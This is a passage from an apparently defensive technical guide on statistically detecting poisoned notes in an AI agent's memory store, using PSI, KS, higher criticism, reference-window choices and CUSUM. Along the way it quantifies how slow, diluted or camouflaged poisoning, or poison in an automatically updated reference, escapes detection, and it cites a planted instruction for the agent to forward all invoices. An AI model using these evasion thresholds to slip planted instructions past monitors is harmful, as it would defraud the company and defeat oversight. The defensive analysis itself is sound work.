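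The slower the poisoning, the more planted notes accumulate before the window is large enough to detect it. At 5% poison, the window needs 1,600 notes, 80 of them planted. At 1%, it needs 36,000 notes, 360 of them planted, and at 0.1% it needs 3.5 million, 3,500 of them planted. At 1,000 notes a week, the accounts team would need 67 years to collect 3.5 million. If a handful of planted notes can redirect a payment, the damage may be done long before then.

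Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, proves a general version of this limit for KS when the contaminated values are shifted copies of clean ones. As samples grow, the test's chance of detecting the contamination approaches 1 if √n × ε × (the KS gap between clean and contaminated values) grows without bound, and the test has no power if that product shrinks to zero. *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2025) puts the sampling error in a KS distance at roughly 1/√n or more, which is 0.032 for 1,000 notes. Since D never exceeds ε, the effect of anything much below 3% poison is too small to distinguish from that error.

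Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated a shift with a PSI of about 0.06, which would take between 9% and 10% poison in the one-bin example. Their power results are therefore a fair guide to detecting poison when about one note in ten is planted, but of little use when one in a hundred is.

### The accounts team's own limit

The team compares 1,000 new notes with 13,000 reference notes and wants a false-alarm rate of 1% a week. The stricter rate raises the required λ to about 21.4. Multiplying λ by 1/13,000 + 1/1,000 gives a true PSI of 0.023, which corresponds to an ε of about 5.5%. The minimum detectable contamination is therefore about 55 planted notes in a week with PSI, and about 61 with KS.

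Someone who plants ten notes a week, as in the first section, stays far below this level. The weekly PSI test would raise an alarm in about 1.8% of poisoned weeks, compared with 1% of clean ones.

A longer current window helps only up to a point, because the reference sample has its own sampling error. With 13,000 reference notes, the smallest share of poison the team could detect with 80% power at the 5% level is about 1.2%, even if it pooled an unlimited number of new notes. A very large reference sample halves the number of new notes needed to detect 1% poison, from 36,000 to about 18,000.

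### Rare bins

The choice of bins can matter more than the amount of data. If all the poison falls in a bin with a clean share of p, the formula simplifies to

χ²(Q, P) = (1 − p)/p.

This is 9 for a bin with 10% of clean notes, 99 for one with 1% and 999 for one with 0.1%. The poison moves the bin's share by almost the same number of percentage points in each case, but a rare bin's share varies much less by chance, so the sample sizes in the last column of the table are much smaller than the others.

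The approximation ε² χ²(Q, P) is accurate only when the poisoned fraction ε is well below the bin's original share p. For 5% poison in a 1% bin, it gives a PSI of 0.25, but the exact value is 0.091. The approximation is too high because the logarithm in PSI grows slowly once the bin is several times its original size.

Rare bins help only if the team has created them. Suppose 1% of clean notes record a change of bank details and all the planted notes do too. If the team groups these notes with other supplier news in a category that makes up 10% of clean notes, χ²(Q, P) falls from 99 to 9. The team should therefore give a separate category to any kind of note that could do serious harm, even if such notes are too rare to matter in an ordinary report.

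Testing that category alone is more sensitive still. In the one-bin example, the other nine bins all shrink in the same proportion, so merging them leaves PSI unchanged while removing eight of the nine degrees of freedom. The required sample for 1% poison falls from 36,000 notes to about 18,000. For the bank-details notes, the team could use a count. It expects about 10 in a clean week of 1,000 notes, and 19 or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. An alert at 19 detects about 13 planted notes with 80% power. A ten-bin PSI with this category as one of its bins needs about 21 planted notes, and one with ten equal bins needs 55. However, the team has to guess the right category in advance, and if it tests many categories separately, it must make each threshold stricter.

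Sudjianto and Burakov see rare bins as a source of false alarms. They warn that an income bracket could dominate PSI if its share of bad borrowers rises from 0.1% to 0.5% while its share of good borrowers falls from 10% to 8%. But the rise among bad borrowers adds only 0.004 × ln 5 = 0.0064 to PSI, and the fall among good borrowers adds 0.0045, both far below the usual threshold of 0.1. With 10,000 borrowers of each kind in each sample, either change would exceed the calibrated threshold of 0.0034 for ten bins. Such a change is very unlikely to be chance, though it may not matter in practice.

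### Categories never seen before

The ε² rule fails when planted notes fall in a category that the reference sample lacks. The theorem in *On f-Divergences* requires the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ to be finite, but here pᵢ is zero. PSI then depends on the constant that replaces the zero share, while the JS divergence is about ½ ε ln 2. Because this is proportional to ε rather than ε², at 1% poison it is over thirty times the value in the one-bin example, and at 0.1% it is about three hundred times that value.

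Listing every note in a new category is simpler and more sensitive than using a drift statistic, which adds nothing useful here. If 0.1% of notes are poison of this kind, a week of 1,000 notes has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

Clean notes can also fall into new categories. A kind of note that never appeared among 13,000 could still make up as much as 0.023% of clean notes (the usual 95% upper limit of 3/n). At that rate, about a fifth of clean weeks would contain one. One such category is manageable, but a team that defines hundreds of narrow ones will see something new every week. The check works best on a short list of notes that should almost never appear, such as an instruction for the agent to forward all invoices.

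### Tests that look harder at the tail

For a numerical feature without bins, the tail of the distribution corresponds to the rare bin, and KS detects changes there poorly. Chance variation in the gap between two cumulative curves is proportional to √(F(1 − F)), where F is the fraction of notes below a given point, so it is largest at the median and five times smaller at the 99th percentile. KS applies the same critical value everywhere, so a gap in the tail must be very large relative to the chance variation there to exceed it.

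The two-sample higher criticism statistic that Huang studies corrects this by dividing each gap by its expected chance variation:

HC = max |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)| / √[H(x)(1 − H(x))(1/n + 1/m)].

Here H is the cumulative distribution of the two samples combined. Huang uses the one-sided version, without the absolute value, because his contaminated values are always larger. He shows that, for a family of bell-shaped distributions with ε shrinking faster than 1/√n, the statistic detects contamination wherever any test could, given large enough samples. KS has no power in that range. His result describes what happens as samples grow without limit, so a team would still have to find the threshold for its own sample sizes by shuffling.

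The simulations in *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) gave similar results. They compared samples of 100 values with a known distribution after shifting 5% to 45% of the values. KS did badly when the contaminated share was small, because 5% contamination can give a D of at most 0.05, while the critical value for 100 values is about 0.13 at the 5% significance level. Higher criticism did well at 5% contamination but became less competitive as the share rose. It suits rare, extreme poison but shouldn't replace KS in every case.

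Huang also describes a tail-run test, which counts how many values in the new sample are more extreme than every reference value. If nothing has changed, there is a 0.5% chance that the two most extreme of the team's 14,000 notes both come from the new week. Two planted notes would therefore be enough for an alarm at the 1% level if they lay farther out than all 13,000 reference notes. A single genuine reference note beyond them would reset the count to zero. In simulations that compared one sample with a known distribution, *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) found that small samples hurt the tail-run test more than they hurt higher criticism.

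### When the clean notes have changed too

The calculations so far assume that the clean notes in the window have the same distribution as the reference sample. If ordinary business has already shifted that distribution, poison can raise or lower PSI. Suppose the farthest bin normally holds 10% of notes, but an unusual week has brought its clean share to 12%, with the other nine bins still equal to one another. PSI is then 0.0041, and adding 2% poison to that bin raises it to 0.0136. That is an increase of 0.0095, compared with 0.0033 for the same poison in a normal week.

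If the clean share has instead fallen to 8%, PSI starts at 0.0049. Adding 2% poison raises the bin's share to 9.8% and lowers PSI to 0.00003, so the poisoned week looks more normal than the clean one would have. *On f-Divergences* explains that when the clean data differ from the reference, the χ² divergence usually changes in proportion to ε instead of ε², and the change can be positive or negative. A low PSI is therefore weaker evidence of a clean week if the team has other reasons to think business has changed.

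### Poison that resembles clean data

The one-bin example makes poison easier to detect because every planted note falls in the same bin. If only half of them do, and the rest are spread like clean notes, 1% poison has the same effect as 0.5% did before, and the PSI test needs about 140,000 notes per sample instead of about 35,000. If only a tenth fall in that bin, the test needs about 3.5 million.

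*MEMSAD* (2026) finds a similar dependence for a detector that scores memory entries one at a time. It derives a minimum number of calibration examples, 4(1 − e)²/ρ², where e is the tolerated sum of the false-alarm and miss rates and ρ measures how far apart the poisoned and clean scores lie relative to their spread. With e at 5%, the minimum is between 1 and 3 for the published attacks it lists and 15 for a hypothetical weaker one with a ρ of 0.5. At a ρ of 0.05 it would be about 1,400. Meeting the minimum doesn't ensure that the detector stays within the tolerated error. One of the published attacks has a ρ of 1.93. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the poisoned and clean scores overlap so much at that value that the two error rates for a single entry add up to at least a third, however many calibration examples the team collects.

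If the planted notes have exactly the same distribution as clean ones on the measured feature, the test raises an alarm only as often as it would in a clean week, even if half the notes are poison. For PSI and the JS divergence, the planted notes only need to fall into the bins in the same proportions as clean ones.

No sample size, threshold or choice among the three statistics changes this. The team can only fix it by measuring something that differs between planted and genuine notes. For example, a false change of bank details may have the same length, subject and distance from the centroid as a genuine one, but it lists an account that the supplier has never used.

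## Choosing the reference data when change is gradual

The last section compared one week of notes with a clean reference sample collected before the attack. In practice, the accounts team has to decide which older notes to use as the reference for each new week. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, lists four options. A fixed reference stays the same until someone resets it. A growing reference starts on a set date and adds every new batch. A sliding reference keeps the same length but moves forward; for example, the team could compare each week with the week before. The last option replaces the stored notes with a model trained on them.

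### The same ramp against three references

Suppose the clean notes never change, and someone raises the poisoned share of the week's 1,000 notes by one percentage point a week, from 1% in the first week to 20% in the twentieth. All the planted notes fall in the farthest of the ten bins, as in the last section's example. If the reference contains a share a of poison and the current week a share b, then

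PSI = 0.9(b − a) { ln[(1 + 9b)/(1 + 9a)] + ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] }.

The table gives the results without sampling noise. The fixed reference is the 13,000 clean notes from January to March, and the growing reference adds the notes from every later week. The last row gives the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Week | Poison in the week | PSI against last week | PSI against everything so far | PSI against January to March |
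|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.0007 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.0005 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.0004 | 0.097 | 0.225 |
| Threshold | | 0.043 | about 0.023 | 0.023 |

The weekly PSI never reaches 0.001, and it falls as the poison increases because each extra point is a smaller proportional change to the farthest bin. The 20 weekly values add up to 0.011, exactly a twentieth of the PSI between the start and the end. Chance alone produces an average PSI of 0.018 between two clean weeks, about 20 times the largest weekly signal. Over the 20 weeks, the week-on-week test would raise about 0.25 alarms on average, compared with 0.20 without poisoning. KS has the same problem, with a D of 0.009 each week against a threshold of 0.073.

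The fixed reference does much better. It has about a 54% chance of raising an alarm by the end of week 4, 85% by week 5 and 98% by week 6, when the store holds 210 planted notes. These chances depend on a calibrated threshold. The true PSI would not pass the traditional threshold of 0.1 until week 13, when the store would hold 910 planted notes.

The growing reference falls in between. By week 20, about 6% of it is poison, which cuts the PSI by more than half. It has a 72% chance of raising an alarm by week 5. If the poison then stays at 20% of each week's notes, the PSI against the fixed reference remains 0.225, but the PSI against the growing reference drops to about 0.026 within another half-year, barely above its threshold.

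A sliding comparison detects gradual change better if the team leaves a gap between the two windows. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) mentions a method that uses non-continuous windows for this purpose. Comparing week 20 with week 7 instead of week 19 raises PSI from 0.0004 to 0.081, well above the threshold.

A gap helps less when the ramp is slower. In the first section's example, the poisoned share took 26 weeks to reach 5%. Comparing the last of those weeks with the one 13 weeks before it has about a 4% chance of raising an alarm, while comparing it with the fixed reference has about a 67% chance. The fixed reference has an even chance of raising at least one alarm by about week 14, after about 200 planted notes. It still detects the slower ramp, but later and after more planted notes than the faster one.

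### How references age

The fixed reference has this advantage only while the genuine notes keep the same distribution. Suppose nobody plants anything, but the share of genuine notes in the farthest bin rises by a tenth of a percentage point a week. After a year, that share has gone from 10% to 15.2% and PSI is about 0.025. Roughly 85% of clean weeks then trigger an alarm, and the team will stop investigating alarms.

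A sliding reference adapts to this change within a week, but it adapts to poison just as fast, so it misses poison added at a constant rate. A growing reference takes longer to absorb both kinds of change, and it becomes slower each year because each new week is a smaller part of the total. After a few years, most of its data comes from business that the company no longer does.

*A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* warns that small windows may cause false positives and large ones false negatives. Calibrating thresholds to the sample size prevents the extra false positives, but tests on small windows still have less power to detect drift. Large windows can miss a short burst of poisoning because they average it with the clean weeks around it.

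### Changes that more data would not reveal

Sampling noise is the only reason the week-on-week test misses the ramp. With unlimited notes, any difference between two weeks would show up, however small. But some changes stay hidden even then, because the windows have the same average before and after the change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes these are for each type of reference:

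- Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length cannot reveal a change that repeats with exactly that length. If the windows are a week long, a pattern that recurs every week looks the same in each of them.
- A fixed reference cannot reveal a later pattern that repeats with the length of the current window and has the same average as the reference.
- A growing reference cannot reveal changes confined to the initial period, if the data afterwards stay constant at that period's average.

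These limits apply even when the statistic itself can detect any difference between two distributions.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on simulated streams of 1,000 items. The current window held 100 items, and the fixed and growing references started with either 100 or 150. In each stream, they ran an MMD test with 2,500 permutations on the pairs of windows and recorded the smallest p-value. They repeated each setup 500 times. Every stream contained a real change, so the correct p-value was zero. The table shows the 10th to 90th percentile range for references that started with 100 items.

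| Change in the stream | Fixed | Growing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats throughout | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Irregular at first, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Irregular at first, then repeating | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results matched the theory in all but one case. At least one type of reference detected each change, and Hinder and colleagues point out that a combination of detectors can miss a change only if every detector in it does. Changing the length of the reference can also help. With 150 items instead of 100, the fixed reference detected the repeating change in nearly every run, because 150 items did not cover a whole number of cycles.

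Each of these blind spots requires the average share of poison to be the same in the reference and in the later windows. If the reference contains no poison, any poison in the later windows breaks this condition. With unlimited data and no change in the clean notes, a clean reference therefore has no blind spot of this type. The risk is greatest for a team that starts monitoring after the poisoning has begun.

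A blind spot can also be useful if it hides expected changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. Windows of one day flagged the weekends, while windows of one week mainly flagged the leak. If the company sends most of its invoices at the end of the month, the accounts team could compare the last week of one month with the last week of another.

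### Poison in the reference itself

If 1% of the notes from January to March were already planted, the smallest share of poison the monitor could detect with 80% power would rise from 5.5% to about 6.7%. References that update automatically are at greater risk because an attacker can keep adding to them. If the team replaced its reference after week 13 of the ramp with data from those 13 weeks, 7% of the new reference would be poison, and the PSI in week 20 would be 0.081 instead of 0.225.

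Network security researchers studied this problem well before language models. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) examined a detector that used principal component analysis (PCA) to learn the normal pattern of traffic on a backbone network from the previous week's data, then flagged traffic that departed from it. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of simulated denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It missed 24% when an attacker had added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links during the training week. Slow poisoning was more effective still, and with increases of only 5% from week to week, an attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

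*Antidote* (2009), a later paper by the same group, replaces PCA with a robust method, one that a minority of unusual values cannot easily distort. This makes this kind of detector much harder to poison. The accounts team could similarly replace the average embedding with a robust estimate of the centre, which would limit the influence of a few extreme notes, but not of many moderately unusual ones.

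Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived limits on how far an attacker can move such a centre. Their detector accepts an item if it lies within a fixed radius of the average of past items, then updates the average with the items it has accepted. Let n be the number of items in the initial reference and i the number of planted items. If the detector keeps everything, the centre moves by at most

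ln(1 + i/n) radii,

a result they credit to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. If the reference has a constant size, the worst case is

i/n radii.

With 13,000 reference notes, moving the centre by two radii takes at least 83,000 planted notes if the reference grows but only 26,000 if it slides. The rule for removing old items makes little difference, because the centre can move at a roughly constant rate whether the item dropped is the oldest, a random one or the one nearest to the new arrival. Kloft and Laskov confirmed this rate for the nearest-item rule in an experiment with real web requests and software exploits.

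These results assume that the attacker supplies every new item. If planted items make up only a fraction ε of the stream and clean ones keep arriving around the original centre, the expected movement never exceeds

ε/(1 − ε) radii,

however long the attack lasts. At 5% poison, the limit is about 0.053 radii. To move the centre by a full radius, the attacker would need to supply half the notes. This is a much stronger guarantee than the one for a growing reference, and the team can enforce it by capping the share of reference notes that come from any one outside source. An attacker who controls many sources could still get around the cap.

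As the centre moves, the detector may start to reject genuine items, which would let the planted ones pull it further. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the detector return to a saved safe state and stop updating for a time if its false-alarm rate passes a set limit. With 5% poison and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the centre moves by at most about 0.063 radii on average. These bounds apply to the centre's movement, not to the damage done.

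A decade later, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found a detector that seemed much harder to poison. They studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. The operators regularly retrained the detector on new sensor readings from a water treatment plant, but only on those that had not triggered an alert. Poisoning failed to hide any of the ten attacks tested at full strength. Weakened versions of four attacks went undetected at first, but adding related sensors to the model or lowering the alarm threshold stopped these too.

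Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the strong internal structure of physical data helps explain the result. For example, a false water level has to agree with the measured flow into the tank. No comparable law connects a note's length, subject and source, so the result may not carry over to an agent's memory.

Learning only from data that raised no alert is not enough to keep a reference clean. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) simulated seven of the attacks on industrial systems in a different way. The detector again learned only from data that had raised no alert, but poisoning succeeded in 45 of 56 combinations of attack, poisoning method and detector setting, often with only a few poisoned sequences. It also succeeded in all four attack scenarios in a simulated chemical plant, although one attack still set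 off some alerts just before the plant shut down. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, so the success rate is close to a worst case.

Poisoning was harder with a lower alarm threshold, with longer input sequences, and with two detectors running in parallel, one on short sequences and one on long ones. In one test on artificial data, poisoning took 8 samples against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence detector and 62 against the pair. Hinder and colleagues also advise combining detectors that have different weaknesses.

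### Gradual drift in simulated robots

A detector can miss change that is slow enough, even when its baseline is clean and fixed. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested this in four simulated walking or running robots. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and detectors monitored the prediction error. Each trial had 300 normal steps, which supplied the baseline, followed by up to 700 steps in which a growing error corrupted the velocity readings. Hong tried 16 rates of growth, with 80 trials for each condition.

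Detection rates rose sharply from nearly 0% to nearly 100% as the drift became faster. The threshold, measured as the error added per step, depended on the robot and on how strict the detector was:

| Simulated robot | Detection threshold |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 |

The size of the prediction network hardly affected these thresholds, because the detector compared errors with their normal variation, and a more accurate network made smaller errors that also varied less. A formula based on the detector's settings predicted the threshold well for most of the robots individually but poorly across all four, so a team cannot safely reuse another system's detection limit.

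The thresholds probably also depend on the length of the trials. A drift of 0.0003 per step adds up to only 0.21 over 700 steps, and it would have grown larger and more visible in a longer trial, so Hong's results do not show that a slow enough drift stays undetectable forever. In the accounts example with a fixed reference, a slower ramp delays the alarm but does not prevent it, provided the poison eventually reaches a detectable level.

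Hong also reports that every detector missed errors that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and concludes that the prediction error contains no information about them. That conclusion may be too strong, since the small size of these errors may partly explain why the detectors missed them. The largest cyclical error was 0.5, whereas the steady drift at HalfCheetah's detection threshold would have reached between 0.21 and 2.8 by the end of a trial.

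At a drift of 0.05 per step, Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell over after 25 steps on average, before any detector had raised an alarm. Hopper also fell in about half the trials with almost no drift, so drift did not cause all the falls. The accounts team could also suffer harm before an alarm if one planted note is enough to redirect a payment, because even the best choice of reference data only shortens the delay in detection. Tests that add up evidence over many weeks, covered in the next section, can shorten it further, but one of them, CUSUM, raised false alarms in over 95% of Hong's drift-free trials.

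### A frozen reference and rules for renewing it

The accounts team can keep a vetted, frozen reference and run a sliding comparison beside it. Together, these give the team a reference that doesn't absorb poisoned data, a way to notice sudden changes, and a safe way to keep up with changes in the business.

To vet the 13,000 notes from January to March, the team can start with the kinds of note that could do the most harm. If 1% record a change of bank details, the team can check all 130 with the suppliers. It can then read a random sample of 300 of the remaining notes. If none is planted, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest are planted, assuming that its reviewers would recognise a planted note. The team then saves the approved notes in a copy that the agent cannot change, together with the bin edges and the version of the embedding model.

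Each week, the team compares the new notes with the frozen reference, the previous week's notes and the notes from 13 weeks earlier. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, it could assign 0.5% to the frozen comparison and 0.25% to each of the other two. The smallest share of poison that the frozen comparison detects with 80% power then rises only from about 5.5% to 5.9%.

If only the comparison with the frozen reference raises an alarm, the change was probably gradual. Alarms from all three comparisons suggest a sudden change. If only the comparison with last week raises an alarm, the notes may have returned to normal after an unusual week.

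Eventually, the business will change so much that the frozen reference is no longer useful. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* points out that most methods for handling drift treat it as harmless and respond by updating the model. An automatic update of this kind would turn an attacker's notes into the new definition of normal. The team should therefore renew the reference only under these rules:

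1. **Require an explanation.** Someone should identify the ordinary cause of the change, such as a new group of customers, and check that it accounts for the notes that moved. The absence of an alarm is not enough to admit a week's notes.
2. **Wait before admitting notes.** A delay of 13 weeks gives suppliers time to complain about missing payments, which may expose planted notes that no statistic detected.
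3. **Vet the new notes as carefully as the old ones.** This includes checking every high-risk note and capping the share from any one outside source.
4. **Compare the candidate with every earlier reference.** Several small renewals can add up to a large shift, just as the weekly changes did in the ramp. Two samples of 13,000 notes are large enough to reveal about 2% poison in the ten-bin example, with 80% power at a 1% false-alarm rate.
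5. **Keep the old reference and a way back.** The team can run both references side by side for a few weeks and test the new one on a stored set of genuine notes. If it flags too many of them, the team should restore the old reference and stop further renewals until it has found the cause.

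## Adding up evidence over time

Even with a frozen reference, each weekly comparison is separate. If a result falls just short of the threshold, the team ignores it, and it has no effect on the next week's test. Yet several near misses in a row can be strong evidence of drift, even if none of them would justify an alarm on its own.

Suppose exactly 10% of clean notes fall in the farthest bin, and someone plants notes there that make up 1% of each week's total. In a week of 1,000 notes, the expected count in that bin rises from 100 to 109. About 19% of clean weeks have a count of 109 or more, so nobody would investigate that count. After ten such weeks, the expected count is 1,090 of 10,000 notes instead of 1,000, and clean data would produce that many only about one time in 600.

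Pooling ten weeks of data works well if the poisoning lasted for all ten. If it began in week 8, the seven clean weeks before it dilute the evidence. The team doesn't know when the poisoning began, so it needs a method that allows for any starting week.

### The CUSUM algorithm

The cumulative sum algorithm, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with one running total. For each observation x, let p₀(x) be its probability in clean data and p₁(x) its probability in contaminated data. The log-likelihood ratio ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)] is positive when x is more typical of contaminated data. CUSUM adds up these ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

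Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)]).

It raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, h. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) points out that this is equivalent to adding up the ratios from every possible starting point to the present and checking whether the largest sum has reached h.

With 1% poison in the farthest bin, a note in that bin adds ln(0.109/0.1) = 0.0862 to the total, and any other note adds ln(0.891/0.9) = −0.0101. A week with x notes in the bin therefore adds 0.0962x − 10.05, which is positive if x is at least 105. The table shows the running total over ten weeks.

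| Week | Notes in the farthest bin | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 107 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 96 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | +0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 106 | +0.15 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 114 | +0.92 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 101 | −0.33 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 115 | +1.02 | 2.29 |
| 9 | 108 | +0.34 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 111 | +0.63 | 3.26 |

With a limit of about 2.8, which gives one false alarm every 100 weeks on average, this CUSUM raises an alarm in week 10. Testing each week's count separately at the same false-alarm rate would require 123 notes in the bin to raise an alarm, and no week would have triggered one. The CUSUM total was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the change began in week 4, so the team can start reading the notes from that week.

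On average, this CUSUM detects 1% poison after 6.6 weeks, by which time about 66 notes have been planted. The separate weekly count takes about 11 weeks, and the ten-bin PSI test, which raises an alarm in 1.8% of such weeks, takes about 55. So most of the improvement over PSI comes from watching the right bin, and a smaller part from adding up the evidence.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, found a similar split when measuring how many tokens a language model writes between the start of a made-up claim and the alarm. Among the cases the detectors caught, replacing a simple linear score with a better one shortened this delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the scores with CUSUM shortened it by another 4.5.

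### How much poison gets in before the alarm

Let γ be the average number of observations between false alarms. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay, to a first approximation, when γ is large. That delay is

delay ≈ ln γ / KL(p₁‖p₀).

Itkin's intuitive explanation is that each observation after the change adds KL(p₁‖p₀) to the total on average, and the total must reach about ln γ to trigger an alarm.

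For a small contamination fraction, KL(p₁‖p₀) is about ½ε²χ²(Q, P), or half the PSI, so

delay ≈ 2 ln γ / (ε² χ²(Q, P)).

Multiplying the detection delay by ε gives the number of planted notes that arrive before the alarm, 2 ln γ/(ε χ²(Q, P)). By this formula, an attacker who plants notes at a tenth of the rate gets ten times as many into the store before the alarm, over a period in which a hundred times as many notes arrive in total.

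In the ten-bin example, χ²(Q, P) is 9. If γ is 1,000,000, which is about 19 years of notes, the formula gives a delay of about 31,000 notes at 1% poison and 3.1 million at 0.1%. The second figure can't be right, because this CUSUM raises an alarm every million notes on average even when nothing has changed, and poison that makes alarms more likely can't lengthen that wait.

The classical result assumes that the change stays the same size as γ grows, and it breaks down when the change is very small compared with 1/γ or of a similar order. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that two older approximations become exact for such small changes:

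γ ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / KL(p₀‖p₁)

delay ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / KL(p₁‖p₀).

The first equation gives the limit h for a chosen γ, and the second gives the delay. The next table shows their results for the example with γ = 1,000,000, assuming the team knows the clean shares exactly and has designed each CUSUM for the rate in that row.

| Poison in the stream | Delay from ln γ/KL | Delay from the small-change formula | Planted notes before the alarm | Time at 1,000 notes a week |
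|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,400 | 800 | 40 | under a week |
| 1% | 31,000 | 11,600 | 116 | 12 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3.1 million | 256,000 | 256 | 4.9 years |

Slower poisoning still gets more notes in before the alarm, but cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% only about doubles the number, instead of multiplying it by ten, and the attack takes 22 times as long. In this example, no constant rate gets more than about 260 planted notes in on average. At even lower rates, a chance alarm usually arrives before the notes accumulate. This cap helps only if the investigators can recognise a planted note, and at 0.1% poison they have to find each one among 999 genuine notes.

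CUSUM also works well when the poisoning rate rises. In the earlier example where poison rose to 5% over 26 weeks, PSI against the frozen reference had an even chance of raising an alarm by about week 14, after about 200 planted notes. With the weekly limit of 2.8, CUSUM on the farthest bin would typically raise an alarm by week 8, after about 70 notes.

### What CUSUM has to know in advance

These delays depend on a correct guess about the poison. The total of the CUSUM designed for 1% poison tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 0.5%. At 0.1%, the CUSUM takes about 68 weeks to raise an alarm, not much less than the 100 weeks between false alarms. If the planted notes land in a different bin, they lower the total and make an alarm less likely.

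The team can run a separate CUSUM for each bin, each with a stricter limit. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes more general remedies. A generalized likelihood ratio test uses whichever alternative fits the recent data best, and a mixture test averages over many alternatives. A robust CUSUM uses one pair of distributions chosen to represent all the clean and contaminated distributions the team considers possible. Each of these detects a change somewhat more slowly than a CUSUM built on a correct guess.

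The clean shares are harder to determine. A share of 10% estimated from 13,000 reference notes has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. If the true clean share is 10.26%, the average time between false alarms falls from 100 weeks to about 30. If the reference is too low by 0.44 points, which has about a 5% chance of happening, the total no longer tends to fall on clean data. For a CUSUM designed to detect 0.1% poison, an underestimate of only 0.045 points has this effect, and the chance of an underestimate at least that large is about 43%. Achieving the 256,000-note delay in the table would therefore take millions of vetted notes, far more than this reference sample contains.

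### CUSUM on successive PSI or KS values

A team that already has a dashboard of weekly drift statistics can also add those up. Itkin's analysis covers any score whose average, after subtracting a constant k, is negative on clean data and positive after the change. For PSI the total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + PSIₜ − k),

with k halfway between the average PSI of a clean week and that of a contaminated one. Itkin shows that the delay depends on how much information the score retains, and that no score does better than the log-likelihood ratio.

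PSI accumulates little evidence over time when the poison is sparse. With 13,000 reference notes and 1,000 new ones, a clean week has an average PSI of 0.0097 with a standard deviation of 0.0046. Adding 1% poison raises the average by only 0.0009. A CUSUM on these values would take roughly 40 weeks to detect the poison, compared with 6.6 weeks for a CUSUM on the bin count. The squaring in PSI causes this delay because it discards the direction of each change. If a bin is unusually full one week and unusually empty the next, both weeks raise the total, although the two changes should cancel.

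The evidence in each week's PSI is roughly proportional to ε⁴, and the evidence in the bin count to ε². Halving the poison therefore cuts the PSI evidence by a factor of about sixteen, but the bin-count evidence by only four. PSI's disadvantage is much smaller at 5% poison. The usual KS statistic has a similar problem, because it gives the size of the largest gap but not its direction, and the gap may occur in a different place each week. CUSUM works better with a signed quantity, such as the change in one bin's share or the gap between the two cumulative curves at a fixed point.

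### When clean data are not stable

CUSUM adds up any lasting difference from the reference, whatever its cause. If new customers raise the clean share of the farthest bin from 10% to 11%, the total rises by about 0.5 a week and triggers an alarm after about six weeks on average. Resetting the total doesn't help, because it starts climbing again immediately.

CUSUM raised false alarms in over 95% of drift-free trials with simulated robots. Hong explains that the method assumes the noise behaves the same way throughout, but the robots' prediction errors changed over time even without added drift. Hong concludes that CUSUM is fundamentally unsuited to this signal. That is fair for the raw prediction errors, but subtracting a predictable pattern first, such as a month-end peak in invoices, may make CUSUM usable on other data.

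*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a case with no stable baseline. The decline its detectors were meant to detect began with the first turn of a conversation, so the data that defined normal behaviour already contained it. The study also tuned a CUSUM on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other language models in conversations without this background decline. The CUSUM detected the planned drift within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Like the thresholds for single comparisons, a CUSUM needs recalibrating when the model changes.

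### Adaptive windows

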